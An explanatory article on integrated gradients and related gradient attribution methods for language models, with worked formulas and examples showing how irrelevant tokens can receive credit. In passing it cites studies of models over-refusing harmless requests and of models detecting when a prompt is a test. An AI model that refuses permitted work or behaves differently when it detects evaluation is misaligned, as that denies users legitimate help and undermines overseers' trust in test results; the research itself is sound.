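# Why integrated gradients can credit irrelevant tokens, and how to check an attribution map

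## What integrated gradients computes, and what it means for a token to be irrelevant

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It splits the output among the network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, and gives each input a score for its share. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on two image models, two text models and a chemistry model. Most people see the result as a heatmap, with the highest-scoring inputs in the strongest colour.

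These heatmaps can look wrong on text because they may highlight a comma, the word "and" or the first word of the prompt more strongly than the words a reader would pick as the reason for the model's answer. Whether this is an error depends on what the method computes and what we mean by calling a word irrelevant.

### One prompt, one prediction, one number

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, gives the example of a language model that continues the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The attribution problem is to work out how much each part of the prompt contributed to that continuation. An attribution is the number assigned to one part, and an attribution map is the set of numbers for all parts of one input.

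A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. The prompt above has five, and many models put a special start marker in front. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training (4,096 per token in Llama-3.1-8B). The rest of the computation is arithmetic on these numbers. Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in the numbers, which is why they are computed for embeddings rather than for a word like "France", which can't be changed by one percent.

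*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the computation in two steps. The network turns all the embeddings into one final vector, and a matrix turns that vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The model therefore outputs many thousands of numbers, but an attribution divides up only one, so the user has to choose which. It could be the logit of "Paris", its probability, or the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

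The attribution map depends on which output is being explained. The token "capital" presumably raises the logits of "Paris", "Rome" and "London" alike. If the output is the logit of "Paris", "capital" should get a good deal of credit. If it is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the shared increase cancels and "France" should stand out. Someone who computes one of these while thinking of the other can easily be surprised by a token's credit even though the attribution is correct.

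The last ingredient is the gradient. For one number in one embedding, it is the rate at which the chosen output changes when that number changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the gradient is 3, raising the number by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. In a linear model the gradients are the coefficients, and Sundararajan and colleagues start from the long-standing practice of multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction.

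### The formula

Integrated gradients extends that habit to functions whose slope changes from place to place:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the network, treated as a function that outputs a single number. The real input x is the list of all the embedding numbers in the prompt, and x′ is the baseline, a reference input meant to carry no information. For text, the 2017 paper recommends a baseline of all zeros, though other baselines give different maps. The index i picks out one number in the list. The variable α runs from 0 to 1 and marks a position on the straight path from x′ to x. The network gets the baseline at α = 0, the real prompt at α = 1, and the average of the two at α = 0.5.

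An integral from 0 to 1 is an average, so integrated gradients averages the gradient for number i along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies that average by the change in number i between the two. It averages because the gradient at the real input alone can be close to zero even when number i had a large effect on the output, a problem known as saturation.

Each token's embedding has thousands of numbers, and each number gets its own attribution. A common way to get one score per token for a heatmap is to add these attributions up. A computer cannot evaluate the gradient at every point on a line, so it sums over a limited number of points, called integration steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough in most cases and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

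The property that made the method attractive is completeness. The attributions add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a short proof. Write g(α) for the output at position α on the path. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all inputs i of the partial derivative of F with respect to that input times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′). Integrating it term by term gives the attributions, so they sum to F(x) − F(x′). The function has to be differentiable along the path, except perhaps at isolated kinks.

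For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, with real input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The gradient is 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂ everywhere, so averaging changes nothing. The first input gets (2 − 0) × 3 = 6 and the second gets (1 − 0) × (−2) = −2. These add up to 4, which is the difference between the output at the real input, 5, and the output at the baseline, 1. The constant 1 isn't attributed to either input because it is also present at the baseline.

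Averaging gradients makes no difference for a linear function, because its gradient is constant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives an example where averaging matters. A firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the amount times the unit price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values gives shares of 18, 82.5 and 30, which total 130.5. Using the average gradient along the straight line from the initial to the final values instead gives roughly 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

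Completeness fixes that total but not how it is split. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging along any other smooth path between the same two points would give the same total with different shares.

### From shared bills to language models

That example uses a firm because the formula comes from economics. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) traces integrated gradients to a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. In the cost-sharing problem, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes it, each input is one participant's demand, F is the cost of meeting all the demands together, and the attribution is that participant's share of the cost. Completeness then means that the shares add up to the total cost.

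Cost sharing is a close but imperfect match for attribution. Sun and Sundararajan note that cost sharing starts from zero demand, whereas an attribution may start from any set of values. Costs in that literature also only go up with demand, but a network's output can go down when an input goes up, so attributions can be negative, like the −2 above.

Choosing an attribution method is partly a matter of convention, like choosing how to split a bill. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and real input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley-Shubik method attributes one half to each. The paper describes preferring either answer as "somewhat subjective".

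The first results of integrated gradients on text looked mostly sensible. In a model that classifies questions by answer type, "how many" got high scores for questions with a numeric answer. In a translation model, most of the attribution for the German "morgen" went to the English "morning".

Integrated gradients was slower to catch on for language models than for image models. Datta, Wang and colleagues, in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, write that it is among the most popular attribution methods in deep learning but is not widely adopted for large language models. Its uses in 2025 and 2026 tend to be practical. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, aim to steer a model towards truthful or harmless answers without retraining it. They explain the log-probability of a good response minus that of a bad one, then mask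 the three highest-scoring tokens and, separately, the three lowest-scoring. They use the resulting changes inside the model to build a correction that they add at run time. With only 5 integration steps, they report a gain of 13.22% in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, for Llama-3.1-8B. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, look for words that make models refuse harmless requests. They compute the scores on a small stand-in model trained to imitate each target's refusals, and feed the top tokens to a generator that writes 450,000 new test prompts for 25 models.

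Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, ask which tokens lead Microsoft's Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. In the smaller model, the top 5% of tokens, mostly multiple-choice delimiters and other formatting, carried about 70% of the total attribution. In the larger model, the top 5% carried about 45%. Researchers in studies like these use the attribution map to make corrections, write test prompts or support claims about how a model detects tests, so a misplaced score carries over into that work.

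### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

A token is irrelevant in a strict mathematical sense if the function does not depend on it at all. Under the requirement that Sun and Sundararajan call Dummy, such an input must get zero attribution. Integrated gradients satisfies this because the gradient for that input is zero at every point of the path. But the guarantee covers almost none of the tokens that people complain about, because hardly any prompt token is irrelevant in this sense. In a model that reads from left to right, the tokens after the position of the prediction are irrelevant because they cannot affect it. The earlier tokens all feed into the attention layers, where each gets some positive weight, however small, even the "of" in "The capital of France is".

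More often, people call a token irrelevant when removing it would leave the answer unchanged. You can test this by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the input and measuring how the output changes. In the simplest version, described on Bau Lab's page, you run the model on the full prompt, run it again without one token, and record the drop in the probability of the answer.

Ablation and integrated gradients measure different things, and they can disagree in either direction. Suppose a function adds two inputs but caps the sum at 1, and both inputs are 1, like two copies of the same clue in one prompt. Removing either copy leaves the output at 1, so both tokens are irrelevant when ablated one at a time. Integrated gradients splits all the credit between them, one half each, because the output rises equally with both inputs over the first half of the path from (0, 0) and is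 flat over the second. The minimum function from the cost-sharing comparison shows the opposite disagreement. Its second input scores zero, yet setting that input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The gap also appears in real models. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) looks for the parts of a conversation that led a model into an unsafe reply, defined as the passages without which the model's new reply is no longer unsafe. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, integrated gradients scored 53.3 at picking out these passages, and the paper's own detector scored 94.4. This is little evidence against integrated gradients as an account of its own formula, but a reader who took a high attribution to mean "the answer would change without this" would have done about as well by guessing on this test.

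Some recent wording makes it easy to confuse a token's attribution with its causal effect. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to models that fill in masked text over many steps. It uses a masked prompt as the baseline and describes the token scores as an exact additive decomposition of the causal effect of inserting the prompt. The total is a causal effect, since it is the difference between a run with the prompt and a run without it, but each token's score is not the effect of inserting that token. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish an attribution from a causal effect, which is a claim about what would happen under an intervention.

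In the remaining sense, which is the loosest and probably the most common, a token is irrelevant if a human reader would not expect it to matter. Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2 a prompt about a person and asked which tokens drove the logit of "liberal". They regard "Columbia" as the decisive word. Integrated gradients gave disproportionate scores to tokens near the start of the prompt, and at some points along the path the largest gradients fell on words like "and". This is surprising to a reader, but reading the prompt can't establish whether "and" is irrelevant to LLaMA.

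Expectations of this kind can affect how scores are calculated. Pu and colleagues divide each token's score by the token's frequency in English, so that content words rank highest. A word a hundred times as common as another therefore needs a hundred times the raw score to get the same adjusted score. That is reasonable if the aim is to collect trigger words for new prompts, but if a refusal depended on "the" or "how", the adjusted scores would barely show it.

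### Where a surprising score can come from

Here is an example with invented numbers, using the earlier prompt "The capital of France is". The logit of "Paris" is 14 at the real prompt and 4 at the baseline. The map gives 4 to "The", 1 to "capital", 4.5 to "France" and 0.25 each to "of" and "is". These scores add up to 10, the difference between the two logits, as completeness requires. A map with 0 for "The", 3 for "capital", 6.5 for "France" and the same scores for "of" and "is" would also add up to 10, so we can't use the total to decide whether "The" should get 4.

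The 4 may be a numerical error. If the gradient changes sharply between two integration steps, the sum misses its values there. A correct total makes such an error less likely, but it is still possible because errors on different tokens can cancel.

The score of 4 may also be the correct result of the formula. The formula collects gradients at blends of the prompt and the baseline. These blends are not text, and what the network does with them may have little to do with how it handles the sentence. In that case, the score comes from the method's definition, and more computation will only reproduce it more precisely.

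It is also possible that the model does depend on "The", in which case the map correctly credits a token that the reader thought was irrelevant. Many language models direct a lot of attention to the first token, whatever it is, and a model may have learned patterns from its training data that no reader would guess.

All three would produce the same heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it is hard to separate errors of the model from errors of the attribution method, and that every empirical test they could think of had this problem. For example, if deleting the top-scoring pixels lowers the output, the reason may only be that the network has never seen an image with holes in it. They therefore turned to an axiomatic approach, which they argued rules out artifacts of the method.

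That last claim now looks too strong, because axioms rule out only the faults they describe. Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method rests on assumptions, which for integrated gradients include the baseline and the path. In an example from Liu and colleagues, integrated gradients satisfies completeness but still gives early tokens inflated scores. They trace the inflation to the part of the path near the zero baseline, where the input is unlike anything in the model's training data.

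In the 2017 paper's question classifier, the name "charles" got a high score as a sign of a yes/no question. Sundararajan and colleagues put this down to an undesirable correlation that the model had learned. They may well be right, since a small training set can easily contain such a quirk, but the score would look the same if they were wrong.

*First Token Matters* (2026) studies why reasoning models begin their replies to harmful requests with "Okay" where ordinary instruction-tuned models begin with "Sorry". It attributes the difference between the logits of those two words to the input tokens, and much of the credit goes to line breaks and instruction verbs such as "Write" and "Generate". The paper concludes that reasoning models prioritize the form of the request over its safety. But instruction verbs tend to come at the start of a prompt, where Liu and colleagues found that the integration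 path inflates scores. Comparing the two kinds of model helps somewhat, because an artifact of position should appear in both. The artifact could still be larger in one than in the other, so the comparison makes the paper's conclusion more plausible without establishing it.

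## Plain gradient saliency, and how gradients become token scores

Some odd scores on an integrated-gradients heatmap come from the gradients themselves, or from the arithmetic that reduces thousands of numbers per token to a single score, and have little to do with the integration. Both sources are easier to see in two older, simpler methods, gradient saliency and gradient times input.

### The slope at a single point

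Gradient saliency takes one forward run of the model and one backward run. The forward run gives the output, for example the logit of "Paris". The backward run gives the gradient of that output at the real prompt, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a vector of 4,096 slopes for every token. A token's score is the size of its vector, usually the length (the square root of the sum of squares):

$$S(x_t) = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} F(x) \rVert_2$$

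Here x_t is the embedding of token t. Liu and colleagues prove that the largest change in the output from moving this embedding a tiny distance ε in any direction is about ε times the length. The score therefore measures how sensitive the output is to the token's embedding, not how much the token contributed. The direction that changes the output most need not lead towards any other word.

Gradient times input comes closer to measuring a token's contribution than the gradient alone. It multiplies each slope by the matching number in the token's embedding and adds up the products. The result estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding went to zero, assuming the slopes stay constant. *GRAIL* (2026), which uses a similar product to reweight tokens during reinforcement learning, describes it as a first-order approximation that takes less computation than integrated gradients. Zeroing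 each token in turn would measure the change directly, but *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) points out that this requires a separate run for every token.

The assumption of a constant slope can fail badly. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

In the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output is 1 − 1 = 0 at the baseline x = 0, and 1 − 0 = 1 at the real input x = 2. The function rises with slope 1 until x = 1, then stays flat. The input is responsible for the whole rise, yet the gradient at 2 is 0, and so is gradient times input (2 × 0). Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2, which is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. It multiplies that average, ½, by the input change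 of 2 to get 1, the full change in output.

A zero score for one input can make another look more important than it is. Suppose we add a second input to the function as 0.05x₂, with x₂ = 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is now 1.05, and the first input accounts for 1 of it. But the gradient is 0 for the first input and 0.05 for the second, so a saliency map highlights only the second. Sundararajan and colleagues use this effect to explain why a gradient map highlights irrelevant parts of a photograph of a fireboat.

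The opposite failure occurs when the slope is steep at an input that barely changed the output. Take h(x) = 10 × ReLU(x − 1.99), again with baseline 0 and input 2. The output stays at 0 until x reaches 1.99, then rises to 0.1. The gradient at 2 is 10, so gradient times input gives 20, which is 200 times the real change. Integrated gradients gives 0.1, provided the steps are fine enough to measure that short slope accurately.

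Nguyen and colleagues list both saturation and instability as weaknesses of plain gradients. They also tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. SmoothGrad would help only a little with h. If the noise is much wider than 0.01, about half the copies land below the kink, so the average slope is about 5, and multiplying it by the input still gives an answer a hundred times too high. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, integrated gradients gave the most reliable attributions.

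Gradient methods that use no path from a baseline can also give high scores to words at the edges of a text. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) finds that most top-scoring words lie at the two ends of the context window, whether words are scored by the length of the gradient or by gradient times input. The path may cause a high score for the first token on an integrated-gradients map, but it's worth computing the plain gradient before concluding that.

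### From a vector to one number

Integrated gradients also produces a vector for each token. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a widely used implementation, returns the whole vector, so the user has to reduce it to one score.

There are several ways to turn a token's gradient into a single score. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) lists the mean of the gradient's components, the sum of their absolute values, the gradient's length, and its dot product with the embedding, which is gradient times input. The word "mean" is ambiguous, because that paper averages the signed components, while *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) averages their absolute values for saliency.

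Choosing between the signed sum and the length can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose the first token has attribution components +3 and −3. Its signed sum is 0 because the components cancel, but its length is √(9 + 9), or 4.24. A second token with components +1 and +1 has a signed sum of 2 and a length of 1.41. The second token ranks higher by signed sum, but the first scores three times as high by length.

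More components can cancel in real embeddings. If all 4,096 components of a token are +0.001, the sum is 4.096 and the length is 0.064. If half of them are −0.001 instead, the sum is 0 and the length is still 0.064. On a heatmap of lengths, the two tokens have the same colour.

The length of the vector of such products also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose the +3 and −3 come from an embedding of (1, 1) and a gradient of (3, −3). These vectors are at right angles, so shrinking the embedding towards zero leaves the output unchanged to a first approximation, and a score of 0 is right. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the embedding becomes (1.41, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, −4.24). Both products are then 0, so the length drops from 4.24 to 0 although the model hasn't changed. The signed sum is still 0, and the gradient's own length is still 4.24, so gradient saliency doesn't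 have this problem.

Completeness concerns sums, so a heatmap has that property only if each token's score is the signed sum of its components. In the LLaMA-3.2 example where early tokens outscored "Columbia", Liu and colleagues instead scored each token by the length of its vector of components. Some of the early tokens may therefore have had large components that cancelled to a net contribution near zero. Their explanation, that gradients are large near the zero baseline, may well be correct, but a map of lengths can't show how much of the output integrated gradients attributed to the early tokens.

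Scoring a token by the length of its gradient also discards the direction of its effect. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured which tokens moved Llama-3.1-70B towards rating a patient's diabetes risk HIGH or LOW by taking the dot product of each token's internal activation with the gradient of the log-odds of HIGH against LOW. Adding a sentence that gave both kinds of diagnostic error equal cost shifted the scores of several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", from HIGH towards LOW. Sundararajan and colleagues also kept the sign when they studied a model that grades eye disease. The attributions were negative inside the lesions and positive around the rim, from which they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Taking absolute values would have removed this difference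 in sign.

Even so, gradient length has worked well for finding important words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added words that gave away the label to training texts. In BERT, a language model from 2018, ranking words by gradient length almost always put the added ones at the top, while ranking by the signed mean of the gradient did so less than half the time. But this test used the length of the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity, and the task was to find words rather than to divide up an output. The result doesn't justify treating the length of an integrated-gradients vector as a share of the output.

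Bastings and colleagues also show how much the methods can differ on one sentence. In a film review, the length of the gradient ranked "eastwood" highest of all tokens, gradient times input ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. Someone checking whether the classifier had learned to respond to actors' names could have concluded that it had or that it hadn't, depending on the method they used.

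### Which output the map explains

The next step is to choose which number to explain. This simplified version of the "Paris" example has only two possible continuations, "Paris" with a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" with 0.1. The gradient-times-input scores are invented.

| Explained output | "capital" | "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | 4 | 3 |
| Logit of "Rome" | 4 | −1 |
| Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" | 0 | 4 |
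| Log-probability of "Paris" | 0 | 0.4 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0 | 0.36 |

As expected, "capital" tops the map for the logit of "Paris" and cancels out of the difference. It also gets nothing in the last two rows, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Those two rows follow from formulas derived by Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*:

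$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_i p_i \nabla z_i, \qquad \nabla p_c = p_c \, \nabla \log p_c$$

Here z stands for the logits and p for the probabilities. For "France", the first formula gives 3 − (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1) = 0.4, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.36. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM, a gradient method for images. The heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's logit heatmap and each rival's.

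An input that raises every logit by the same amount can get an arbitrarily large score on a logit map, even though it changes no probability. In a second paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) built such a case from VGG19, an image classifier. They summed the activations at the top-left position of a late layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The probabilities and their heatmaps did not change, but the logit heatmaps now highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog.

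This modification was deliberate, but it could also happen by accident. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't penalize a shift common to all logits. A punctuation mark that raised every logit equally would get a high score on a logit map, and integrated gradients would reproduce that score.

Probabilities also have a drawback, because the scores shrink as the probability approaches 1. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the score for "France" would drop from 0.36 to about 0.04, although the token's effect on the difference between the two logits would be the same. Lerma and Lucas therefore accept logits for methods that use a single gradient and prefer probabilities for path methods, whose intermediate points are less likely to be saturated. Not all the experimental evidence supports this preference for probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable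 AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that, for both kinds of method, attributions computed from logits located the relevant image regions better than those computed from probabilities.

Bastings and colleagues found that switching between logits and probabilities made a clear difference only for integrated gradients. This makes sense for two-class classifiers like theirs. At any single input, switching from the logit to the probability multiplies every gradient by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path, and that number varies from point to point, so using probabilities gives more weight to the part of the path where the predicted probability is near 0.5.

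The difference between two logits avoids both problems. Any shift common to both logits cancels, and the scores don't shrink as the model becomes certain. The difference also equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. But it changes the question to why the model preferred one token over another. Yin and Neubig gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model continued with "barking". With gradient times input, the token just before the prediction, here "from", usually scores highest. When they explained "barking" rather than "crying", the credit went to "dog", and when they explained "barking" rather than "walking", it went to "stop".

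The score for "from" is probably correct, though it looks like an error, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing" and so rules out most of the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) adds that many tokens in a large vocabulary mean nearly the same thing and compete for probability, which makes the score of any single one hard to interpret. Someone who wants to know why the model predicted a word about dogs should therefore compare it with a word that isn't about dogs.

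Yin and Neubig also tested the comparison on 12 kinds of grammatical contrast, such as "themselves" against "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". The maps for differences were usually better at picking out the word that decides the grammar than the ordinary maps, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow when the deciding word was further from the prediction. The maps were judged against what a grammarian would consider decisive, so the result shows more directly that the contrast is useful than that it is faithful to the model.

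Sometimes there is no obvious alternative token to compare with. When Liu and colleagues had LLaMA-3.2 continue a series of numbers, its predicted probability was spread over about 20 number tokens. A map for the correct token, "84", showed only which inputs raised that token's score. For such cases, they instead explain the model's confidence, meaning how concentrated its probabilities are on a few tokens.

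### Colours and corrections

Heatmaps are often scaled so that the strongest token in each one gets the full colour, which hides the size of the scores. Suppose a model's probability of refusing a request is 0.500 at the baseline and 0.501 at the real prompt. The prompt has four tokens, and their scores of 0.004, −0.003, 0.002 and −0.002 add up to the change of 0.001. Dividing each score by the largest gives 1, −0.75, 0.5 and −0.5. A second prompt raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, with scores of 0.8, −0.6, 0.4 and −0.4. Scaling these gives the same four values, so the two heatmaps are identical.

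In the first case, the colours may show only numerical error. Captum can return the completeness gap with the attributions, and a gap of 0.002 would be twice the total and half the top score. A small total doesn't prove that a map is noise, since scores of 5 and −5 may reflect two real effects that cancel. A reader needs to see the total, the gap and the raw scores to tell these cases apart, or at least a single colour scale for all prompts.

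Rankings lose the same information. Pu and colleagues draw a heatmap of the 20 strongest refusal triggers, using percentiles within each model. A dark cell means that a trigger ranks high for that model, but its effect may still be small.

Their frequency correction is a bigger intervention, because it changes the order of the tokens:

$$\mathrm{AdjIG}_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{\mathrm{freq}(x_i)^{\beta}}$$

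They set β to 1, which divides each score by the word's frequency. The adjusted scores no longer add up to the change in output. The division also can't correct an error that depends on the prompt, because "the" gets the same divisor whether or not the model relied on it. Two equally common words keep the same ratio of scores, even if that ratio was wrong. For rare words, the division magnifies the scores along with any numerical error in them. If one word is 10,000 times rarer than another, an error of 0.0001 on the rare word counts as much as a real score of 1 on the common one.

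The fragment "ians" is one of the top triggers for the Qwen and Gemma models. Pu and colleagues suggest that related models inherited it from their safety training, which is plausible because many names for groups of people end in "ians". But "ians" rarely occurs as a whole word, so if its frequency came from a list of whole words, dividing by that frequency could have been enough to push it to the top. Comparing the rankings before and after the division would help separate the two explanations. The paper's main evaluation measures how often models refuse the generated prompts, which is a reasonable test of the prompts but not of the attribution.

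*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) uses attributions to choose which words to alter in an attack, and leaves out punctuation because it could make the scores "less faithful to the semantic content of the text". But scores that are faithful to the text's meaning may not be faithful to the model. If a classifier relies on exclamation marks, leaving out punctuation hides that reliance.

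Correcting for common words may also be less necessary than it seems. In the study of language and the brain, function words already had low attribution scores on average in all three models. A high raw score for a function word is then an exception worth investigating rather than scaling down.

Token scores that highlight readable content words are not necessarily reliable either. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) studied a film recommender that reads a written profile of each user. It grouped the profiles by the model's internal activations and used gradient attributions to find key terms for each group. The groups looked well separated, but they agreed no better than chance with the genres that 1,500 users had actually reviewed.

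## Why the axioms allow credit for a token that never matters

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients by the axioms it satisfies, which are properties they think any attribution method should have. These axioms allow a high score for a token that makes no difference to the output, even when the integration is exact. A function of two inputs is enough to show this.

### What each axiom requires

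Sundararajan and colleagues begin with sensitivity (a), which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients break this axiom when the function is flat at the real input. But sensitivity (a) doesn't apply to an ordinary prompt with an all-zero baseline, because practically every number in every embedding differs from the baseline.

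Sensitivity (b), also called the dummy requirement, guarantees zero attribution only for variables on which the function doesn't depend at all. Even a tiny dependence removes the guarantee, as does one that appears only at points that correspond to no text. The axiom therefore covers almost no token in a language model.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal attributions, even if their architectures differ. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output back through the network by their own rules, break this axiom.

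Linearity requires that if a network computes a·f₁ + b·f₂, its attributions are a times those of f₁ plus b times those of f₂. The map for the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit is therefore the "Paris" logit's map minus the "Rome" logit's map.

The symmetry axiom requires two variables to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Two embedding numbers in a trained language model are hardly ever interchangeable, so the axiom rarely constrains a real attribution map.

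Integrated gradients satisfies all of these as well as completeness. The 2017 paper adds that completeness implies sensitivity (a), but *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* points out that this doesn't hold for every method, because a complete method could give the credit to an input that hasn't changed from its baseline value. Integrated gradients always gives such an input zero, so the implication holds for it.

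### All the credit for a comma

Let x₁ be 1 if the word "France" is in the prompt and 0 if it is absent, and let x₂ be the same for a comma. The model computes

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 6\,x_1(1 - x_1)\,x_2$$

The product x₁(1 − x₁) is zero when x₁ is 0 or 1, so the output at every real input is just x₁, which is 1 with "France" and 0 without it. Adding or removing the comma in a real prompt therefore never changes the output.

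Take (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the real input. Both variables equal α on the straight path, so the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1} = 1 + 6(1 - 2x_1)x_2 = 1 + 6\alpha - 12\alpha^2, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2} = 6x_1(1 - x_1) = 6\alpha - 6\alpha^2$$

Each variable changes by 1, so its attribution is the average of its gradient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1 + 3 - 4 = 0, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3 - 2 = 1$$

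Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the comma and none to "France". The comma's gradient is zero at all four real inputs but reaches 1.5 halfway along the path, so its whole score comes from points between those inputs.

More integration steps don't help. With the gradient taken at the midpoints of 10 equal intervals, the scores are 0.01 for "France" and 1.005 for the comma. With 100 intervals, they are 0.0001 and 1.00005. The scores approach 0 and 1, which add up to the correct total, so the completeness gap shrinks towards zero too.

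The comma's score breaks none of the axioms. Dummy doesn't require this score to be zero, because the output depends on x₂ when x₁ is 0.5. Symmetry doesn't apply, since swapping the variables changes the output at (1, 0). Sensitivity (a) doesn't apply because both variables differ from the baseline. If the baseline were (0, 1), only x₁ would differ, and integrated gradients would correctly give x₁ a score of 1.

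Implementation invariance does not rule out credit for an irrelevant token. The simpler function G(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has the same output as F at every real input, but the axiom treats them as different functions because they differ between those inputs. The scores for G are 1 for "France" and 0 for the comma, the opposite of the scores for F. Similarly, two language models could give the same answers to every possible prompt and still have different attribution maps.

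By linearity, the attributions for F are the sums of those for its two terms, x₁ and 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂. The comma's score comes entirely from the second term, which is zero at every real input but gives −1 to "France" and +1 to the comma. These cancel in the total. Increasing the coefficient can make the wrong score as large as one likes without changing the model's behaviour on real prompts. If the 6 were a 60, for example, F would give −9 to "France" and 10 to the comma.

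Gradient times input does no better overall. At (1, 1) it correctly gives the comma 0, but it gives "France" −5, although removing "France" lowers the output. The Shapley-Shubik method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages the resulting changes over all possible orders. In this example it evaluates the model only at the four real inputs, so it correctly gives 1 to "France" and 0 to the comma.

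*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, but here two methods that satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and symmetry give opposite results. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred integrated gradients to the Shapley-Shubik method partly because of the computation involved. The pixels of a 10,000-pixel image can be switched from baseline to input in far too many orders to run them all, and each sampled order still takes a run of the network for every pixel. They also suspected that mixtures of input and baseline features could be unlike anything in the training data. That objection is fair, since the Shapley-Shubik method does well here partly because all four combinations count as real prompts.

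The example shows only that such a score is possible. It would take experiments to find out whether trained networks contain terms like 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂. Such a term is zero on all real text, so adding it wouldn't change the training loss, and training doesn't directly favor creating or removing it. For a language model, the points between the baseline and the input are blended embeddings that the model never received in training.

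### Two copies of one clue

A different function raises the question of what counts as an error:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

The output is 1 if either clue is present. When both are present, removing only one doesn't change the output, as with the capped sum earlier. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each clue is 1 − α, which averages ½, so each clue gets ½ of the credit.

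Any method that satisfies symmetry and completeness must give this answer. The two clues are interchangeable, so symmetry requires their scores to be equal, and completeness requires the scores to add up to 1.

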